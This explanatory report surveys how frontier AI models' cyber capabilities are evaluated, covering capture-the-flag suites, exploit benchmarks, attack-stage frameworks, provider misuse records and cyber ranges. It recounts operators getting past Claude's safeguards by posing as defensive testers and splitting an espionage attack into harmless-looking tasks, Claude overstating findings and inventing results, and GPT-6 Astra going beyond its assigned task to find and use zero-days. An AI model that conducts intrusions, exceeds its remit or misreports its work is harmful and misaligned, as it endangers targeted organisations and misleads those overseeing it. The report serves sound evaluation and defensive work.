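# Evaluating the cyber risks of frontier AI beyond vulnerability exploitation

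## What do cyber evaluations of AI models measure today?

A cyber evaluation tests an AI model's ability to attack or defend computer systems. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on their new models, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own, and security companies such as Irregular build others. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI began testing frontier models, the most capable at the time, only in November 2023. AISI started by asking chatbots questions, then gave models security puzzles, and later added simulated company networks.

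Most testing covers one part of an attack, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Normally the software's maker learns of the vulnerability and issues a fix, called a patch, after which only unpatched machines remain open to attack. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker doesn't yet know about, so even careful owners have no patch to install.

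In these tests the model works as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line. A language model on its own only produces text, so software called a scaffold supplies the tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The budget is a measure of the computation spent, and scores tend to rise with it, so a score means little unless the budget is reported too.

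### A capture-the-flag task from prompt to flag

The standard test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string called the flag.

In an easy, invented example, the evaluators build a small website for a fictional library and put the flag on a page that only the librarian should be able to open. They give the agent the site's address, an ordinary reader's account and a command line, and prompt it to find the flag on the site and submit it. The agent logs in, inspects the server's responses, and notices that the site stores each visitor's role on the visitor's own machine. The vulnerability is that the server never checks whether this role is genuine. The agent exploits it by changing "reader" to "librarian" and requesting the page again. The page opens, and the agent submits the flag.

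A short program scores each attempt by comparing the submitted string with the correct one, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt, and a false claim of success earns no points. Because a model may behave differently from one run to the next, evaluators repeat each task and average the results. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, recent models were given five runs at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the easier tasks and up to 50 million on the harder ones.

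### AISI's narrow tasks and the cyber time horizon

AISI calls its collection of such puzzles narrow cyber tasks. They cover website attacks, cryptography, exploit development, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The suite had 95 tasks in the spring of 2026 and 96 by July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches the suite's four tiers to levels of human experience. The lowest tier suits a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

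No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later two could complete most of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's figures for the expert tier: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 2.8-point gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. An earlier AISI post put Mythos Preview at 73%, so the published figures for that model alone differ by 4.4 points. The top two models' lead of at least 16 points over the others is harder to attribute to noise.

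By contrast, every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks in the suite since at least February 2026. Evaluators call this saturation, meaning that models score so high that the test can no longer rank the strongest ones against each other. A saturated test still has some uses. AISI ran a 70-task subset to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 performed as well as closed models released four months earlier.

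AISI also uses the suite to measure the pace of progress. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets that rate at 80% and caps every attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which means AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

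AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by a little under three in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from the work of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks.

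Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trend lines, but AISI's tasks were too easy to measure their horizons precisely. To find the task length at which success drops to 80%, evaluators need tasks on which the model starts to fail. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token cap. With no failures on the longest tasks, evaluators cannot tell where reliability would begin to fall, and the upper error bars become very wide. Without the cap, AISI cannot calculate a horizon for such models.

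The token cap keeps the measure usable and makes models from different years comparable, but it understates what the newest ones can do. AISI acknowledges this limit. In its simulated networks it allows 100 million tokens, forty times the cap, and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. AISI leaves open whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

### Exploits against a real browser engine

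One remedy for saturation is to test models on harder targets. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and in other browsers built on the same code. V8 is difficult to exploit because its developers have added defences, including a sandbox meant to confine the damage when something goes wrong inside it. *ExploitBench* leaves the standard defences on. It also gives the agent a description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it, so it tests whether the agent can build an exploit, not whether it can discover the vulnerability.

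Earlier tests of this kind often stopped at a crash. *CyberGym*, for example, uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, and the agent's main task is to produce an input that reproduces a known vulnerability. Crashing a program is far short of controlling a machine, so Lee and Brumley split the progression from crash to control into 16 stages, each with its own automatic check. To test whether an exploit can read memory it should not reach, for example, the grading program places a fresh random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The check repeats with new numbers so that a guessed or copied answer fails.

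Each agent had three runs per vulnerability and 300 turns per run. A turn was one round of thinking and one use of a tool. A stage counted if any of the three runs reached it. For five of the nine models, the table shows how many of the 41 vulnerabilities the model took to each level.

| Model | Reached the vulnerable code | Triggered the vulnerability | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside the sandbox | Ran code of its own |
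|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass/fail test that counted crashes would have put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview fairly close together, at 27 and 37. At the last stage, GPT-5.5 scored 0 and Mythos Preview scored 18. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one vulnerability when OpenAI's Codex scaffold replaced the uniform one, but that gain is small compared with the gap between the two models.

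ExploitBench stayed hard for less than four months. Lee and Brumley's paper is dated 15 May 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI used the benchmark to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI ran that test itself, on a version of the model with fewer restrictions than ordinary users get.

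OpenAI also worried that the perfect score might reflect contamination, meaning that the answers were already in the model's training data. It therefore built an internal port of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's results table, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the port. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, compared with 78.5% on the original benchmark. Contamination or harder vulnerabilities could explain the steep drops for both models, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Astra still outscored Sol on the port. During the runs, it also went beyond the assigned task by finding two zero-days and using them in its exploits.

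### FrontierCyber: real systems with nothing planted

Capture-the-flag tasks use planted vulnerabilities, and ExploitBench uses ones that have already been found and published. Irregular designed *FrontierCyber* to avoid both. Each challenge gives the agent a real system, such as a phone, router, database or browser, with a fixed objective and starting position. For example, the agent might start as a phone app without special permissions and have to obtain a file from the downloads folder. A hidden flag still proves success. Nobody tells the agent where to look for a vulnerability, and on up-to-date systems nobody, including Irregular, knows in advance whether there is a way in.

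Testing models on their ability to find unknown vulnerabilities removes much of the advantage of memory, since no one has published solutions to them. It also brings the test closer to an attacker's position. But without a planted vulnerability, evaluators can't be sure whether a model that finds nothing missed something or had nothing within reach to find.

Irregular deals with this in several ways. Before any model runs, it predicts each challenge's difficulty from factors such as the programming language, the amount of earlier scrutiny and the strength of the defences, and sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It estimates a model's ability from the whole suite and puts little weight on any single challenge. It also adds markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a web browser cannot legitimately learn which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an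 app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reached the flag.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, which number seven according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

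The rise from 34 to 86 is solid evidence of a stronger model, because both models ran on the same snapshot of the suite. The difficulty labels are less reliable for these models, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones and Sol did about equally well on all three levels. Irregular treats the labels as predictions that need correcting against results. The 86 solved challenges do not represent 86 zero-days, because some use older software with a known vulnerability. Irregular reports "multiple" zero-days but gives no count. One let Astra run commands on the server of a widely used database, and it affected several releases, including the latest. Another let Astra execute code in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attack would have needed a second exploit to escape.

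Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities fell short of successfully attacking fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes such an attack, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. Both findings can be right, because the targets were different and OpenAI used an expert-led assessment while Irregular used a standard suite.

A test on live software also goes out of date in a way that a puzzle does not, because vendors patch what the models find and zero-days become published vulnerabilities. Irregular therefore compares models only when they run on the same snapshot at about the same time. It treats a June run and a September run as not comparable, even on an identical snapshot.

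Newer models have come out since September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a further round of cyber evaluations. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated network with no planted route, in every completed run. Some tests are not yet saturated. Astra scores 42.4% on ExploitGym, another large set of exploitation tasks, in the table that noze reproduces. The unsaturated tests tend to be the newest, and scores on ExploitBench rose from 18 of 41 to 41 of 41 in under four months.

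### The case for concentrating on exploitation

Testers have good reason to put so much effort into exploitation. A machine can check whether an exploit returns the random number, so evaluators can run thousands of attempts, compare models on equal terms and let others repeat the work. Lee and Brumley's study took 2,337 runs. A test of whether a model could talk an employee out of a password has no such automatic check.

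The skill was also scarce. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 vulnerability of the kind in ExploitBench, even when the vulnerability is already public, which suggests that few people can write one. If the shortage of skilled people has been holding some attackers back, a model that supplies the skill removes that obstacle, so it makes sense to track closely whether models have it.

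A single zero-day in a common database or browser can also do widespread harm, because it exposes every organisation that runs the software, and none of them can install a fix until the maker has written one. OpenAI's highest risk level for cyber capability, Critical, is defined partly by whether a model can produce zero-day exploits for well-protected systems without human help. An evaluator who can afford only one kind of test could reasonably choose vulnerability exploitation.

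A high exploitation score does not show that a whole attack would succeed, because real operations chain many different tasks together, as Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* points out. It also does not show that the model could deceive anyone or that defenders would lose. On Irregular's short single-skill tasks, Astra's success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, compared with 85% for Sol. In evasion, which means operating without triggering detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

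## Which stages of an attack do exploitation tests leave out?

A real attacker has to pick a victim, get a foothold, keep it, and then do something profitable or damaging with it. Exploitation tests leave out most of that work. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the evaluators choose the target and often give the agent an account on it before the task starts, and the task ends when the agent submits the flag.

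### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

The best-known list of stages comes from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence a kill chain, a term from US military doctrine. The sequence is also known as the attack chain. The paper is for defenders facing well-funded groups that attack the same victims for years.

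The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is a well-documented example. The thieves took some 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, uses press reports and expert analyses to map the breach onto all seven stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What the attackers did in the Target breach |
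|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | May have learned about Target's suppliers and internal network from web searches and public files |
| Weaponisation | Packs remote-access malware and an exploit into a file | Probably hid malware in an email attachment |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the victim | Emailed it to a refrigeration contractor, whose stolen login opened the way into Target's network |
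| Exploitation | Triggers the code, through a software flaw or a person's mistake | Ran malware on the tills that copied card data as customers paid |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor to keep access | Kept access to the contractor's systems and got from Target's billing system to its tills, by an unknown route |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for steering the operation from outside | Kept a connection to Target's network for weeks, by an unknown method |
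| Actions on objectives | Pursues the actual goal | Sent 11 gigabytes of stolen data to outside servers over two weeks |

Nothing in the public account suggests that the attackers used a rare exploit. A version of the till malware was sold on criminal forums for $1,800 to $2,300. A director at the security company McAfee called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". But the attackers also benefited from mistakes by Target that had little to do with the malware. Target's security software raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the tools for moving data out, and the security team did not react. Target also appears to have left its card systems poorly separated from the rest of its network. An evaluator could learn little from a model's ExploitBench score about whether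 the model could have carried out this breach.

ExploitBench and similar tests cover building an exploit, which is part of weaponisation (the second stage), and running it, which is exploitation (the fourth). An agent in a capture-the-flag task may also do a little reconnaissance, such as inspecting how a website responds, but it isn't asked to work out which contractor holds a password to a retailer's network. These tests mostly leave out delivery, installation, command and control, and the theft itself.

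These gaps matter because an attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues describe the exploit as "but one change in a broader process", and illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered that the attackers had a new zero-day. In March, the attackers reused the exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, which got them past the defences that had caught them before, but a defence at another stage stopped them. By June, the defenders had protection at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

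The argument has limits. Blocked attackers can try again, as these did, and someone with a valid password can skip stages.

### The ATT&CK catalogue

Seven stages are too coarse for designing tests. For example, lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, has no stage of its own. Hutchins and colleagues put it under actions on objectives, while the Senate staff discuss it under installation. An evaluator who wrote one test per stage could easily miss it.

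The ATT&CK catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is much more detailed. It sorts the behaviour of real attackers into tactics and techniques. Tactics are goals, such as lateral movement or exfiltration, which means getting stolen data out of a network. Techniques are methods of reaching those goals, and many have several sub-techniques. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of the catalogue that covers company systems.

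MITRE also changes its categories sometimes. Until April 2026, the defence evasion tactic covered both hiding from security systems and disabling them. MITRE then split it into stealth and defence impairment (*Updates*, 2026). The distinction is useful for testing, because an agent that can switch off a monitoring program may still be bad at staying unnoticed. But researchers need to regroup results from studies that used the older version before comparing them with newer results.

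ATT&CK gives evaluators a list of techniques to test, but doesn't weight them by how widely attackers use them. A technique that thousands of criminals use every day has an entry just like one that a few intelligence agencies have used once. With hundreds of techniques and a limited budget, evaluators need some way to choose which to test.

### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stages

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed choosing which stages to test by how much they cost attackers. They argue that the main danger of frontier AI is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. The cost of those stages has kept many attackers out. Their four-step method tracks the cost of a fixed set of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket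 of goods.

The first step is to fill the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They settled on seven types:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or open a malicious file
- malware
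- denial of service, which overwhelms a service until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which tricks a website into running the attacker's commands on its database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a page that other people open
- zero-day attacks

Three of the seven attack types are defined by the kind of vulnerability they use, so even this set leans towards exploitation. The types also overlap. The Target breach, for example, began with phishing and depended on malware.

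The second step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that seriously hinder an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues used incident records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and surveyed ten of Google's own offensive security experts. The experts estimated the cost of repeating each stage of 13 major attacks, including the Target breach, and had to assume that a Google security expert of medium skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

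| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

These figures partly support the current emphasis on exploits, because exploit development is part of weaponisation, the most expensive stage. But weaponisation also includes writing malware, and the survey does not separate the two. Reconnaissance is the second most expensive stage, and exploitation tests barely cover it.

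The estimates are rough because each attack had one or two main assessors and a single unusual case could distort an average. For example, including the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign raised the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

In the third step, evaluators build tests for the bottlenecks. The tests should measure how much a model reduces the cost of a stage, for example by comparing its completion time with a human's or by checking how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. In the fourth step, evaluators combine these measurements across the basket into a cost differential score. A higher score means the model could change the economics of attacks more.

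Rodriguez and colleagues only partly completed the last two steps. The results they published for a model are task success rates, which don't translate directly into money or hours saved. A model that solves 40% of evasion tasks doesn't necessarily cut the money or time evasion takes by 40%, because an attacker may have to check every failed attempt, and a failure in a live network may end the whole operation.

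### Fifty tasks and an early result

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's lighter models at the time, on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Some tasks required exploiting a single machine, others required carrying out an operation without being detected, and others required achieving a broader goal in a simulated network. The model was allowed 30 commands per task.

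Gemini solved 11 of the 50. Rodriguez and colleagues grouped the results by skill:

- 40% in operational security, which covers avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible
- 30% in malware development
- 11.11% in reconnaissance
- 6.25% in vulnerability exploitation

In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also argued that evaluators were neglecting areas where AI showed promise, and named evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access to a compromised system).

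The ranking of skills is based on very few tasks. The paper gives percentages without counts, but 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 would match all four percentages and add up to 11 of 50. If those counts are right, Gemini solved one of 9 reconnaissance tasks and one of 16 exploitation tasks, so its reconnaissance rate is almost twice as high only because there were fewer reconnaissance tasks. Solving one more exploitation task would have doubled the exploitation rate to 12.5%, above the rate for reconnaissance.

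The gap between operational security and exploitation is harder to explain by chance. If the model were equally likely to succeed at every task, a gap at least this large between those two groups would occur about 4% of the time. But this is the largest of the six gaps between the four groups, so the evidence is weaker than the 4% figure implies.

The tasks also varied in difficulty. Gemini solved six of the ten tasks in the two easiest tiers but only five of the 40 in the two hardest. If a larger share of the exploitation tasks were hard, Gemini would have scored lower on them even if it were equally good at both skills. Another possible explanation, from Rodriguez and colleagues, is that the operational security tasks depended less on typing long sequences of commands without a mistake. In that case, the 40% partly reflects the tasks' format.

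The result is now mainly of historical interest. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra did far better at exploitation than at evasion, the reverse of Gemini's pattern. The test suites differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but an evaluator who used the 2025 ranking to decide which skills to watch would have been badly misled.

The argument for looking at costs survives better than the ranking does, because it doesn't depend on any particular model.

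### What a saving at one stage is worth

A hypothetical attack might require 300 hours of skilled work: 40 for reconnaissance, 100 for exploit development, 100 for lateral movement and 60 for stealing the data. A model that makes exploit development ten times faster would cut that stage to 10 hours, saving the attacker 90 hours, or 30% of the total.

If a stage takes a share *f* of the total work and the model makes it *k* times faster, the model saves *f* × (1 − 1/*k*) of the total. Here *f* is one third and *k* is 10, so the saving is 30%. Even a model that wrote exploits instantly could save only a third of the work, because the other 200 hours would remain.

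A model that halved the work at every stage would save 150 hours, more than the model that excels at writing exploits would save. An exploitation test would rank the two models in the wrong order for this attack.

The tenfold cut also changes which stage is the bottleneck. Exploit development now takes 10 of the remaining 210 hours, which is under 5%, so it no longer counts as a bottleneck under the 10% rule. Lateral movement takes almost half the time. If the next model makes lateral movement ten times faster, the total drops from 210 hours to 120. As models get better at exploitation, this attacker gains less from further progress there and more from progress at the stages that exploitation tests leave out.

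Reusing an exploit also reduces the share of the attacker's time that goes into developing it. Suppose the attacker uses one exploit against 100 similar companies but repeats the other stages for each. The 100 hours of exploit development then average one hour per victim, compared with 200 hours for the other stages. Making exploit development ten times faster would save less than half a percent of the total time.

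This reasoning assumes that the attacker could complete every stage given enough time, which is often untrue. A gang with nobody who can write a browser exploit won't produce one however long it spends. A model that writes the exploit makes an otherwise impossible attack possible for that gang. Describing that change as a 30% saving would be meaningless, but an exploitation test would detect it.

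The barrier can also be at another stage. If the gang can buy a working exploit but can't find its way around a large company network, a model that writes exploits doesn't give it the help it needs. Whether a stage blocks an attack or only adds time or expense depends on the attacker as well as the attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it increases the speed and scale of attacks. But their survey can measure only throughput uplift, because its imaginary attacker is a Google security expert who can already carry out every step of an attack. If the attacker had been a small criminal gang, the survey might have produced a very different list of bottlenecks, including some steps the gang could not complete however long it worked.

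### What attackers have asked models to do

Records of actual misuse can be used to check such estimates. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, spread over all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK they used.

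Most users wanted help with preparation and concealment. Of the 832 accounts, 67.3% used Claude to develop malware, 64.7% to disguise files or code, 55.9% to collect data from a compromised machine and 54.9% to weaken its defences. None of these four activities is vulnerability exploitation. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that attackers are becoming more dangerous because they use AI in later and more complex stages of an attack. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

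In the longer analysis, Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques hardly changed over the year and that activity stayed concentrated in the early stages. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in high-risk users. Anthropic devised the risk rating, which adds up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Because the points are added instead of multiplied, a user with working malware and no known victim can still score highly. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the jump from 33% to 56% does not show a rise in successful attacks.

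Anthropic also concludes that attacks are becoming more autonomous, which makes the usual signs of a dangerous attacker less reliable. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so using many techniques no longer shows that an attacker knows much. Anthropic expects the scaffold to matter more, especially if it lets a model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

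The third conclusion, from June 2026, is that ATT&CK had no entries for this kind of behaviour, such as an agent deciding for itself where to go next in a network. In October, MITRE added AI-related techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. These additions narrow the gap, but Anthropic had asked for broader categories that cut across the whole catalogue and describe how an agent combines techniques.

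### GTG-1002

Anthropic's main example of an autonomous attack is an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

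The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies doing defensive tests. Their scaffold broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The operators stepped in at a few points, mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes.

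The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude. In the ATT&CK mapping, it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques, and several low-risk users used more. An evaluator who tested each technique separately could have found nothing remarkable about the group. Its system for carrying results from one stage to the next set it apart, and separate tests of each stage cannot measure that.

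There are reasons to be careful with Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic infers this from patterns of activity and from the number and speed of requests, which reached several operations per second. That rate shows that software was sending the commands, but it doesn't establish how to count the work, and Anthropic never explains whether the percentage refers to commands, hours or something else. A human decision to approve an intrusion takes minutes but may matter more than a thousand automated scans.

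Critics also objected that Anthropic published none of the technical evidence that usually accompanies this kind of report, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files. Other companies could have used that evidence to search their records for the same group, and outsiders cannot check the scale of the campaign or its attribution to China without it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see Claude's abilities, and its report recommends using AI for defence.

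Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is useful for designing tests because a capture-the-flag task rejects a false flag immediately and without penalty, while a false report during an operation can waste hours or lead the attacker to try a bad password on a monitored machine.

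### Misuse that providers cannot see

Unlike the GTG-1002 case, the examples from Google's records that Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025 are mostly requests for information, code or text. Users researched known vulnerabilities and the staff of target organisations, and asked for more persuasive fraudulent emails. A few asked for help with later stages of the chain, such as finding sensitive documents in a large collection or automating theft from compromised Gmail accounts. The examples touch every stage, but they don't show how many of the attempts worked.

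A provider's records include only the activity it noticed on its own service, so they are not a reliable basis for weighting the parts of an evaluation. Ten times as many banned accounts asked for malware development as for lateral movement, but that does not mean malware development should count for ten times as much. Anthropic cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models, and no provider can watch someone run an open-weight model on their own computer. Guru and colleagues also included only those banned accounts for which they had enough detail to identify techniques.

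Detection may also work better for some stages than for others. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use a model to write malware and another 1,000 use it for lateral movement. If the provider catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, its records will contain 500 malware cases and 50 of lateral movement, although the two were equally common. A similar skew could occur in practice, because a request for ransomware looks suspicious on its own, while many of the commands for moving through a network are ones that administrators also use. GTG-1002's operators took advantage of this ambiguity. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the records for this skew.

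The bias also changes over time. After the ATT&CK study, Anthropic adjusted its detection systems to look for the techniques that high-risk users favoured. If next year's records show more lateral movement, attackers may have changed their behaviour, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting that technique.

Providers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. It also relayed the report's claim that AI has removed state-sponsored hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. But WDBO quoted Anthropic as saying that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that the company had picked the most notable and novel ones. Cases selected this way can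 show that lone criminals sometimes achieve what only states could do before, but not how often.

Misuse records are better evidence for adding a stage to an evaluation than for removing one. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement are enough to justify testing that stage. Their small number is not a reason to leave it out, because attackers may have needed little help, the models may not yet have been good at it, safeguards may have blocked the requests, or most of the activity may have gone unnoticed.

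## Can a model carry out an intrusion from start to finish?

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can attempt a whole attack. Evaluators use it to test whether a model can connect the stages, for example by finding a password on one machine and working out which other machines accept it. AISI adapted public capture-the-flag tasks for some time before it began building its own ranges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), those tasks were too simple and unrealistic for this purpose, and they represented defensive monitoring poorly.

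### How evaluators build and score a range

A range consists of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A hypothetical range that represents a bus company has ten machines in three subnets, which are parts of a network separated by firewalls. One subnet holds the public website, another the office computers, and the third the payroll database. The evaluators give the agent an ordinary employee's account on one office computer and tell it to obtain the payroll records.

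This starting access makes the task much easier, because the agent doesn't have to break in from the internet or deceive an employee. The evaluators also plant a route to the goal, which might have six steps:

1. Find out which machines the office computer can reach.
2. Find a password that someone left in a shared folder.
3. Log in to the file server with it.
4. Gain administrator rights on the file server.
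5. Get from the file server into the payroll subnet.
6. Copy the payroll records.

Each step has a milestone that a program can check, such as a flag that only an administrator of the file server can read. An agent that gains administrator rights and then uses up its token budget gets credit for 4 of the 6 steps. After each run, the evaluators reset every machine and start the next run from the same position.

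Evaluators can report the average number of steps completed or the share of runs that reach the goal, and the two can give very different impressions. Suppose an intrusion takes six steps, the last of which is stealing payroll records. If five runs out of ten complete all six steps and the other five complete none, the average is three steps. If all ten runs stop after the third step, the average is also three, but the model never steals the records.

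Partial credit has another weakness when the steps have a fixed order. The score shows where an agent got stuck, but not whether it could have completed the later steps. An agent that never finds the password in the shared folder scores 1 out of 6, even if it could easily have done everything after that.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges work much like this. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial system. AISI describes the networks as small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them.

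In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. For GPT-5.5, the news site gentic.news relayed an early AISI result of 2 out of 10, but AISI gave 3 out of 10 in its May post on time horizons and did not comment on the change. This difference of one run in ten is too small to matter when comparing the two models.

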